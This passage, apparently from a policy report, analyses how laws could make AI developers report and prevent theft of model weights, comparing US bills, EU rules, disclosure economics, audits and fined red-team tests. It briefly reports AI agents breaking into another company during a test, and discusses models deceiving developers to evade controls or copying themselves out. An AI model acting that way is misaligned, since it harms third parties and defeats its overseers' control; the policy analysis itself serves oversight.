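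Legislators had considered wider definitions of a reportable incident. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both required developers to report theft of model weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. New York dropped that definition when it aligned its law with the one California later enacted.

The EU's code lists copying model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. But the code binds only the developers that sign it. The EU's AI Act, which the code elaborates, defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. A developer that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that caused no harm. The Act also exempts models used only for research before they reach the market. Acme might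 rely on that exemption if it never planned to sell the stolen model.

The FRONTIER Act covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights and does not mention injury. A developer would have to report an intrusion even if it did not know whether the intruder had finished copying the weights. The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers attempted theft, if the developer thinks the attempt had a credible prospect of success. It includes near misses in which luck prevented a theft, such as when a spy reached the weights but gave up before copying them. Known thefts are so rare that officials would probably learn mostly from attempts and near misses.

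Broad reporting triggers can produce reports that help nobody. If an Acme engineer opened the wrong folder, that might count as unauthorised access to weights, and the company would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Drafters could let developers list such minor cases in a quarterly report and keep the 72-hour deadline for access by outsiders, access by employees who may have acted deliberately, and any copy of the weights that has left the developer's control.

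Two gaps would remain under both bills. Acme might know that a foreign intelligence service had been in its office network for months but not whether it had reached the weights. That knowledge could fall short of the "reasonable belief" that starts the FRONTIER Act's deadline. And a cloud company that holds a copy of Acme's weights is not the developer, so it would have no duty under the bill to tell anyone about a break-in. A statute could close both gaps by requiring anyone who holds frontier weights to report any intrusion into a system connected to those weights.

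### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets.

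Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released a summary, but not the full text, of a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

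### Two incidents at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The public learned of it only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it from unnamed sources. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but decided against telling the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

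OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but a company is badly placed to judge whether an attacker works for a state. An intelligence agency might recognise a group it already tracks from details that mean nothing to the victim. If companies had to report only attacks by states, they would have to make that judgement themselves, so the duty to report should not depend on who the attacker was.

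None of the triggers based on weights would have covered the 2023 intrusion, because the hacker took ideas. RAND's researchers have pointed out that stolen techniques can help a rival for years. Techniques are hard to define in a statute, though. Employees discuss them in ordinary conversation, and few companies could list them all. It would be easier to require a report whenever an intruder enters certain systems, such as those where staff store training code or discuss unreleased models.

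The second incident became public much faster. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own, built on two of its models, and had acted in ways it had not anticipated during an internal test. Nobody stole any frontier weights, but the models had harmed another company before OpenAI had finished testing them. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident.

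Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think each condition is open to dispute. The public did not know whether the agents in OpenAI's test had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

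Their main objection is that a developer often cannot tell whether these conditions hold without an investigation, which the report is supposed to make possible. The same objection applies to a rule that covers stolen weights only if they lead to an injury. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, along with other events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures.

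The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "loss of control" even when it causes no harm, a rule that would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. But the bill does not define the phrase, so a developer could argue that it had lost control of a test and not of a model.

### How soon a report is due

Shortening the reporting deadline does little to speed up notice when a theft goes undetected for months. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated, intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days before discovery. If Acme took that long to notice a theft, officials would learn of it by day 137 under a 15-day deadline and by day 125 under a three-day deadline, which is only about 9% sooner.

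When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. The FRONTIER Act starts it when the developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer could not wait for certainty, which might take months or never come. If the period started only on confirmation, a company could delay its report by prolonging its inquiry.

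Early reports will often be wrong. Fireworks AI, for example, had to correct its first notice weeks later. A rule can allow for this by requiring a short notice first and details later. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cloud providers and other important services, requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Arnold and Llerena also favour a simple notice where a full report would interfere with stopping an attack.

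Legislators should settle the main definitions themselves. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but left an agency to define which attacks count. Four years later there was still no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to change the list of reportable events as they learn more. A statute could make theft of model weights reportable from the first day and let an agency add other events later.

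### Who receives the report and what it contains

After a model is stolen, the FBI and the intelligence agencies can try to identify the thief, watch for signs that the model is in use, and warn likely targets. A California emergency office can do little about a foreign intelligence service. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on threats to national security, and criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of what states learn about developers' internal use of AI.

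Each additional recipient of a report is another possible source of a leak. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to know, but it would also let every state attorney general opt in to receive reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours if a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. If the foreign intelligence service behind a theft learned of the report, it would know that Acme had noticed, and might cover its tracks or use the model sooner.

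Delaying public disclosure can therefore be justified, and other disclosure rules already allow it. In April 2024, hackers took call records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. The company learned of the theft that month but announced it only in July, because the US Department of Justice twice approved a delay on grounds of national security or public safety. The government had the details in the meantime.

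A report's contents matter as much as its deadline. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require little more than the date, a brief account of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, though the FRONTIER Act would let officials require more by regulation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to identify any known attacker, method of entry and failed safeguard. The EU's code is the most demanding, according to METR. Developers must explain the root cause and the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

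After a theft of weights, officials would first need to know which model the thief took, whether the copy was complete, what the model can do without its safeguards, and whether the intruder is still inside. Acme could probably answer most of these questions within 72 hours. The next report should explain how the intruder got in and which suppliers or equipment were involved, so that officials can warn Beta if it uses the same ones.

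### What breach-notification laws achieved

In 2003, California began requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been exposed, and the other states followed over the next 15 years. Because they acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) analyzed identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. The result is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims also never complain, and a breach notice may prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would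 hide part of the laws' benefit.

A fall in identity theft could mean that companies had improved their security or that customers had protected themselves after a warning. Murciano-Goroff (2019) examined companies' behaviour directly in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* The paper measured how up to date companies' web server software was, since old versions often contain known flaws, and found that the laws had at most a modest effect. Updating server software is one of the cheapest precautions a company can take. If disclosure laws had so little effect on that, a similar law would be unlikely to make a developer spend $1 billion a year on defences against states.

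Notification laws also work better when a breach has identifiable victims. A shop that loses customers' card numbers knows whom to notify, and those customers can cancel their cards, take their business elsewhere or sue. When a state steals an AI developer's model weights, the future victims may be patients in a hospital that has never dealt with the developer, and neither they nor the developer can know who they will be. Even if the developer announced the theft, those patients could do little to protect themselves. Only an organisation that can protect many people at once, usually a government, could make much use of the warning.

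### The SEC's four-day rule for investors

Since December 2023, the SEC has required public companies in the US to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The rule now applies to Anthropic, which could conclude that a theft was not material if it expected to lose few customers.

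Some companies have disclosed attacks by states anyway. In January 2024, a week after detecting the attack, Microsoft told investors that Russian state hackers had read senior executives' email, although it reported no material effect on its operations. In March it added that the hackers had reached some of its source code. Many companies reported incidents they did not consider material, so in May an SEC official asked them to report such incidents under a different part of the form.

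Evidence on the rule's effects is mostly descriptive because, as with the SEC's annual disclosure rule, there is no comparison group. The law firm Paul Hastings counted disclosures over roughly the first year and found about 60% more than before the rule. Fewer than one in ten described a material impact. The rule made companies report more, but the count does not show whether they became more secure.

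Older evidence suggests that companies keep quiet about the worst attacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when the withheld attacks came to light. The paper concluded that managers disclose an attack mainly when investors already suspect one.

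If Acme faced no liability, an announcement would have to cost it $35 billion to make it buy its defences, the same as the fixed penalty needed at a 30% chance of detection. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price, a 0.7% fall is about $8 billion and a 3.6% fall is about $40 billion. So an honest announcement would probably cost Acme too little to make it buy the defences, while the exposure of a concealed theft might cost enough. The comparison is rough because few companies in the study were that large, and the attacks that managers withheld were probably more serious to begin with.

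### The incentive not to look

A developer has to report only the thefts it knows about, so a reporting duty can discourage monitoring, just as a fixed penalty for losing model weights can. Suppose Acme has a 10% chance of suffering a theft each year, and announcing one would cost it $5 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and official scrutiny. Cutting its chance of detecting a theft from 30% to 5% would then save it an expected $125 million a year.

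A company can avoid reporting a breach without its managers planning to. They might decline to pay for longer log storage, or close an inquiry once the intruder appears to have left. A lawyer might advise engineers not to write down suspicions they cannot confirm. Each of these decisions has an innocent explanation, so an inspector would struggle to prove that the company was trying to avoid a report.

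A developer that discovers a theft may still keep quiet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that outsiders will expose the theft within a year. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a year of silence could bring fines of up to $365 million. The table assumes that Acme would pay the full $365 million and suffer the $5 billion loss if outsiders exposed the theft, and that a confidential report would cost it $50 million in staff time and answering officials' questions.

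| | If Acme must report publicly | If Acme may report confidentially |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Expected cost of a year's silence | 10% × $5.365 billion = $0.54 billion | $0.54 billion |
| Cheaper choice for Acme | Stay silent | Report |

The fine would have to be at least $45 billion, nearly everything Acme has, to make it report publicly. If reports were confidential, Acme would report without a larger fine, but only if it trusted the recipients. If it thought the chance of a leak was more than about 10%, staying silent would again cost it less than reporting.

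If a report is confidential, customers, investors and victims do not find out about the theft. Such a report costs Acme so little that it gives the company almost no reason to buy the $1 billion defences. It is useful mainly because it lets officials respond after a theft.

Penalties on individuals can make concealment less attractive, because the person who decides to keep quiet bears some of the risk. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and hid the breach from federal investigators. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. A reporting law could require a named executive at each developer to certify every three months that the company has reported every known theft and has kept its monitoring running. If the certification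 didn't cover monitoring, an executive could avoid learning about thefts and still sign truthfully.

### Making developers look

HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, deals better than most AI proposals with organisations that don't know whether they had a breach. Its rules treat a breach as discovered on the day the organisation knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. They also presume that improper access to patient data is a reportable breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The FRONTIER Act lacks both rules. If it had them, Acme could not use missing logs as a reason not to report.

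"Reasonable diligence" is still vague when an intruder is trying to hide, so a statute should also state what a developer must record and for how long. After SolarWinds, the White House told federal agencies to keep important logs quickly searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. That would cover the longest intrusions in Mandiant's data, which averaged 393 days. Developers should have a similar duty to log every attempt to read or copy the weights, and to keep the logs on separate machines so that an intruder cannot easily delete them.

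Records are useful only if somebody searches them, so a regulator could require an outside team to look for hidden intruders at each developer every year and report its findings directly to the regulator. This would be a security mandate, although a narrow one, since the regulator would have to specify monitoring but not the rest of the developer's defences.

### Protecting companies and employees who report

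Aviation encourages reporting by promising leniency. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. The leniency does not cover accidents or crimes. Because NASA is not the regulator, people can report problems without writing to the agency that might punish them.

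The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers much broader protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, in a civil or criminal case. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. Victims could still sue using evidence they found independently, but the public would have no right to see the report, so victims might not know to look for evidence.

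This protection could weaken a security mandate. If Acme reported that a spy had used an employee's unsupervised access, Acme's lawyers would argue that a regulator could not use the report to require supervision. The exception for national security might defeat that argument, but a court would have to decide. A narrower clause could waive fines for developers that report promptly and completely, keep the report itself out of court, and expressly let the regulator order repairs and inspect the developer. It could also let officials tell people injured in an attack that a theft had taken place.

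Employees are the other likely source of reports, since someone on Acme's security team may know about a theft that managers want to conceal. SB 53 protects California staff who report a violation of the law. But a theft that has hurt nobody is not reportable, so concealing it is not a violation. According to METR, staff responsible for managing risk are also protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's actions create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A security engineer might not know whether such a theft meets that test, or whether their job counts as managing risk. Illinois also bars retaliation against employees who disclose violations in good faith. Its law doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

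*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it does not protect employees from dismissal for doing so. An earlier discussion draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Restoring them would do more to get thefts reported than cutting the reporting deadline by a few days, because an employee can reveal a theft that the company would never have reported.

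### Investigators with legal powers

A report contains only what the developer knows and chooses to write. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed details that existing reports would not include, such as how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings and how well it had secured the test. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published its own investigation the same day. Outsiders could not have studied the agents' messages and reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation, which another developer might refuse.

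The FRONTIER Act directs officials to review incident reports, but its reporting section gives them no power to demand documents or question witnesses. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue subpoenas to check whether developers had complied with the reporting duty. That would help uncover unreported incidents, but a developer might resist a wider inquiry into why its defences had failed.

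US defence contracts already require contractors to report a cyber incident affecting protected defence information within 72 hours, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Department of Defense access for its own analysis if asked. The duty to report applies even if nobody was harmed. An AI developer that sells to the department may have accepted these terms, but they cover only systems that hold such information or support certain critical work. Those systems may not include the machines that store its model weights. Congress could apply the same terms to model weights whether or not the developer has a defence contract.

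The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, is the usual model for an independent investigator. Congress created it in 1967 and later made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation. It can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or write regulations, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits over damages. These limits give airlines less reason to treat investigators as opponents. Victims can still sue, and they can use much of the factual evidence the NTSB's staff collect.

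In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to try to do the same for cyberattacks, but it did so by executive action and the board had no subpoena power. The board's report on the Exchange Online intrusion criticised Microsoft's security in detail and led the company to promise changes, so voluntary cooperation can work with a company that depends on government customers. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. Because the board was created by executive order, it can also be abolished by one, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

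In November a group of House members launched a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents itself, through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services, according to Lau and colleagues. Unlike congressional committees, a caucus has no subpoena power. But committees change leaders after elections and usually question witnesses in public, which suits neither technical forensics nor the handling of secret intelligence.

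A statutory board for AI would need staff with security clearances who can examine a developer's networks. It would have fewer cases than the NTSB and might wait years for a confirmed theft. It would also have less evidence, because a spy may have deleted the logs, whereas the NTSB can usually recover wreckage and flight recorders. The board would learn more if it could also investigate attempted thefts and intrusions that did not reach the model weights. It would need the power to order a developer to preserve its records from the first day, because a company that keeps logs for 90 days could lose the evidence before investigators arrived.

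## Combining these duties with tests and minimum standards

Unlike liability and insurance, a security mandate can work even if nobody discovers a theft. But mandates have failed in other industries, and their critics have good arguments.

### Objections to a mandate

One objection is that regulators know less than the companies they regulate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that overseeing AI agents well takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. An official who wrote detailed rules for Acme's network might require the wrong things.

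A regulator can partly avoid this problem by requiring a result and letting the developer choose how to achieve it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other US industries, describes how this worked for chemical facilities. The government set 18 security objectives, such as deterring theft, and each site proposed its own measures. Requiring a fence at every site would make little sense for a university laboratory on an open campus, which could control access to its building instead.

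Judges, insurers and customers also know less than developers. Only strict liability leaves the whole judgement to the developer, but under it Acme treats $100 billion of harm as if it were $3 billion.

Critics also argue that rules go out of date. The US Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found it irrelevant. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that several AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Those thresholds missed early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. As computing gets cheaper, the same thresholds will also start to cover small companies far from the frontier.

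Ball proposes regulating companies instead of models, and a mandate can do that. It can also set a goal that stays relevant as technology changes, such as preventing state attackers from copying weights. The alternatives also become outdated, since courts judge negligence partly by existing industry practice and insurers learn from past claims. Developers can update a security framework quickly, but they can also use an update to weaken its commitments.

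Companies may comply only on paper. The US Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multi-factor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. In the payment card industry, some automated scanners used for certification missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

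These failures are a reason to inspect companies, but inspections require staff. The US health department's privacy office covers more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators. A regulator of five or ten frontier developers could inspect each of them often. Insurers' questionnaires and companies' annual reports to investors encourage the same box-ticking, and there is usually no inspector to discover it.

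The hardest objection to answer is that perhaps nobody yet knows how to reach SL5. RAND now considers SL5 feasible for isolated facilities that only run models, but not for a developer's whole business. A law that required it everywhere immediately would either stop frontier development or go unenforced. The lower levels also lack finished standards. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with official and industry standards, and found no explicit standard for several important measures, including monitoring how staff and software interact with the weights.

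A legislature could instead require SL3 now, SL4 by a fixed date, and SL5 only for facilities where engineers know how to build it. It could also forbid developers to train models above a stated level of danger until they can protect those models. The other rules do not make SL5 easier to reach. Strict liability would make a developer pay for failing to stop an attack that nobody could have stopped, though it might persuade the developer to delay a dangerous model. Disclosure works best here, because a developer can truthfully say that it cannot stop an attack by a state.

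Finally, strict rules would delay American developers while Chinese competitors carry on, but a Chinese competitor that received a stolen American model would gain much more than a few months. A mandate also removes one commercial reason to neglect security, because every domestic rival would bear the same expense. It would make Beta harder to steal from too, so Acme's defences would save society closer to $8 billion a year than $2 billion.

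### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI developers and a fourth option with no compulsory standards.

| Model | Who checks | Security required | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, helped by government testers | Roughly SL3 measures, plus SL3 to SL4 results for the most powerful models | Fines, suspension of work, publicity |
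| Authorisation for federal use | A private assessor that the developer chooses from an accredited list | SL1 to SL3, SL4 or SL5, depending on how sensitive the government's data are | Loss of federal business |
| Industry certification | Auditors accredited by an industry consortium | Whatever the members agree | Loss of the certificate, publicity |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody | None | None |

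Only the first model would bind developers without their consent. It would sort them by how much computation they use in training, with the strictest duties above 10^26 operations. They would have to submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo regular audits and simulated attacks. Because the model relies on computation, it is open to Ball's objection about thresholds.

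The proposed fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and add, for example, $5 million a day. Over a year that comes to about $1.8 billion, more than enough to make Acme buy the defences. But the proposal caps total fines at a share of annual revenue, for example 2%. With sales of $30 billion, Acme would pay at most $0.6 billion, less than the $0.84 billion it would save overall by leaving the defences out. The power to suspend work is a stronger threat, because at the 40% profit on extra sales assumed earlier, losing all its sales for 26 days would cost Acme more than $0.84 billion.

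The second model sets the highest standard, requiring the equivalent of SL5 from a developer whose AI models handle secret intelligence or inform military decisions. But the developer could decline the work. If Acme earned less than $0.84 billion a year in profit from such contracts, it would give them up rather than pay for the defences. The government would then lose access to Acme's model, and the weights would be no safer.

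Industry certification could draw on developers' expertise, and members might take rules more seriously if they had written them. The electricity industry's record is discouraging, though. Its reliability council ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully comply, and the council asked Congress for enforcement powers, which it received in 2005. A later government review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover NIST's recommendations.

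Mitch and colleagues rate the government-enforced model highest for security and likely compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. These ratings are judgements, because public data were too scarce to show which existing regime had produced the best security. The team's 17 interviews also included few current employees of AI developers. The study has stronger evidence that schemes without independent checks tend to have gaps.

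### The EU's minimum stops short of states

The EU's code of practice is the closest thing in force to a minimum standard. A developer that signs it must set a "security goal", which lists the attackers it undertakes to keep out, and adopt measures adequate to meet that goal. The list need only include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. According to METR, a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's control counts as an insider.

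This minimum roughly matches SL3 on RAND's scale. Part of it would also help against states, since an engineer recruited by a foreign service would still be an insider. But a developer could meet the minimum with no plan to stop a state's hackers from entering through its network or suppliers. Acme could sign the code, set the minimum goal, and leave out the $1 billion defences.

The developer first assesses its own security and sends its framework and model reports to the European AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Adding leading state-backed groups to the minimum would make the goal a mandate for something like SL4. The EU would then need a way to test whether a developer had met it, because developers can comply only on paper with a goal that no one can check, just as they can with a detailed rule.

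### Auditors, verifiers and safe harbours

Several US designs use outside checkers without setting a minimum level of security.

Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The developer must provide the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read it on site. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

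METR calls the Illinois audit a procedural audit because it checks whether the developer followed the required processes and its own framework. If a developer commits only to SL3 in its framework, the auditor can confirm compliance without considering an attack by a nation-state. The law also requires expertise in the safety of frontier models, which is different from expertise in detecting espionage. Illinois could make the audits much more useful by requiring the auditor to state the strongest class of attacker that the developer could probably stop, and the evidence for that opinion.

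The first version of California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A private body designated by the state attorney general would have issued the certificate. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) reports that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, after many changes.

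The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a voluntary framework for independent assessments, run by a state agency and taking effect on 1 January. The immunity in the original bill may not have survived the amendments. Under a 2026 version of the bill analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a verifier could check whether a model complied with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The first kind of audit would add little protection against theft of model weights by nation states, because California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. The second would help only if the standard covered the storage of weights and named state attackers. AB 1405, a separate California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors, which would help developers find an auditor but would not specify what the audit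 should cover.

A safe harbour can be worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes. Even if buying the defences freed Acme from all damages, it would save only $0.46 billion a year, the same as under negligence. If SL3, which Acme already has, were enough to earn the same protection from liability, Acme would get certified, stop paying damages and leave its security unchanged. A legislature that offers a safe harbour for thefts should therefore require defences against states, and should expect the offer to attract few developers. Ball's proposal covers only misuse by customers, so it would not clearly protect a developer whose weights were used by a thief.

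Developers usually choose and pay these private verifiers. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers could choose the most lenient agency. Supporters reply that the government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. But officials would then have to re-examine the verifier's technical judgements, and if they can do that, they have less need for private verifiers. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning verifiers to developers and charging the developers a fixed fee.

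Connecticut is trying a milder version. Its new AI law lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. These are risks of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a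 model evading its developer's controls, or a cyberattack.

Weak protection of weights would rarely meet that test. An evaluator might conclude that a state could steal Acme's model, but a 10% chance of theft in a year is hard to call imminent, and the harm would come only after the theft. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and would override some state laws. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

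In late September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so if an auditor found that a developer could not stop an attack by a state, the developer could carry on as before.

| Design | Who checks security | Against which attacker |
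|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, overseen by the European AI Office | At least insiders and non-state outsiders |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Whichever attackers the developer's framework covers |
| California SB 813 | A verifier approved by the state, if the developer volunteers | Depends on the standard the verifier applies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators whom developers may pay | No minimum reported; evaluators look for imminent catastrophe |
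| White House accord | An outside auditor | None in its reported terms |

None of these designs clearly requires a developer to withstand a state.

### Fining a failed test

A regulator could hire a team to simulate a state's attack on each developer every year, and fine any developer whose weights the team copies. Suppose the team would succeed against Acme 80% of the time without the $1 billion defences and 20% of the time with them. As with a penalty for theft, avoided fines have to cover $0.84 billion of the defences' yearly cost. The defences cut the chance of a fine by 60 percentage points, so the fine must be $0.84 billion ÷ 0.6, or $1.4 billion.

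That is one twenty-fifth of the $35 billion penalty needed for an actual theft at a 30% chance of detection. A state steals Acme's weights in only one year in ten, and most of those thefts go unnoticed, so Acme would owe a penalty for theft in about 3% of years. A test takes place every year, and the testers know whether they succeeded. Nobody has to identify a foreign service or trace any harm, and Acme can easily pay the fine. If Acme also faced liability for real thefts, a $1 billion fine would be enough.

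Fining failed tests also avoids the incentive to monitor less that penalties for theft create. Better monitoring would lower Acme's expected fine by helping it catch the testers before they finished copying.

The size of the fine depends on how well the test distinguishes strong defences from weak ones.

| Testers' success without the defences | Success with them | Fine needed per failure |
|---|---|---|
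| 80% | 20% | $1.4 billion |
| 30% | 10% | $4.2 billion |
| 95% | 75% | $4.2 billion |
| 5% | 3% | $42 billion |
| 100% | 100% | No fine works |

A regulator can learn little about whether Acme bought the defences if the team testing its security is so weak that it seldom gets in or so strong that it always does. The regulator should therefore calibrate the test before attaching large fines to it, perhaps by running it without penalties for the first two years.

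Even with the defences, Acme would fail one test in five through bad luck and pay an average of $0.28 billion a year. The incentive depends only on the difference between what a developer pays after failing and after passing, so the government could charge $1.12 billion for a failure and pay the developer $0.28 billion for a pass. A developer with the defences would then pay nothing on average, and one without them would pay $0.84 billion a year. Several years of results also give better evidence than one of whether a developer has the defences. If results in different years are independent, Acme would pass three tests in a row about half the time with the defences, and less than 1% of the time without them.

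A more serious problem is that a developer might prepare for the test instead of for an attack by a state. Suppose Acme could spend $0.2 billion a year on blocking the testers' usual methods, which would cut their success rate from 80% to 20% but leave the real chance of theft at 10%. With a fine of $1.4 billion, Acme would avoid $0.84 billion in expected fines and save $0.64 billion overall, whereas it would only break even by buying the real defences. To prevent this, the testers would have to change their methods every year, keep them secret and arrive unannounced. The regulator would also need to inspect for safeguards that a test might miss, so a fine for failed tests works best alongside a minimum standard.

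Fines under existing laws are far smaller than this. A cap of 2% of revenue, as in RAND's example, would limit Acme's fine to $0.6 billion. The defences would then save Acme $0.36 billion a year in expected fines, which is too little to justify them even with liability added.

### Can testers imitate a state attacker?

Government testers can imitate real attackers more closely than private testers can. According to Mitch and colleagues, some US government teams use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese and Russian hackers. Government tests can also run longer. A commercial test typically lasts two or three months, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Military teams have worked with national laboratories since at least 2022 on tests designed for AI systems.

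RAND's attacker classes suggest how strong an attack these tests could imitate. An OC4 operation involves about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, so imitating one at each of five developers would cost up to about $50 million a year. That is small compared with the $1 billion Acme would spend on its defences, though recruiting 500 people with the right skills would be harder than funding them. An OC5 operation can cost $1 billion, which no government would spend on a yearly test. A government would also hesitate to use secret hacking techniques in a test, because Acme's staff might learn of them.

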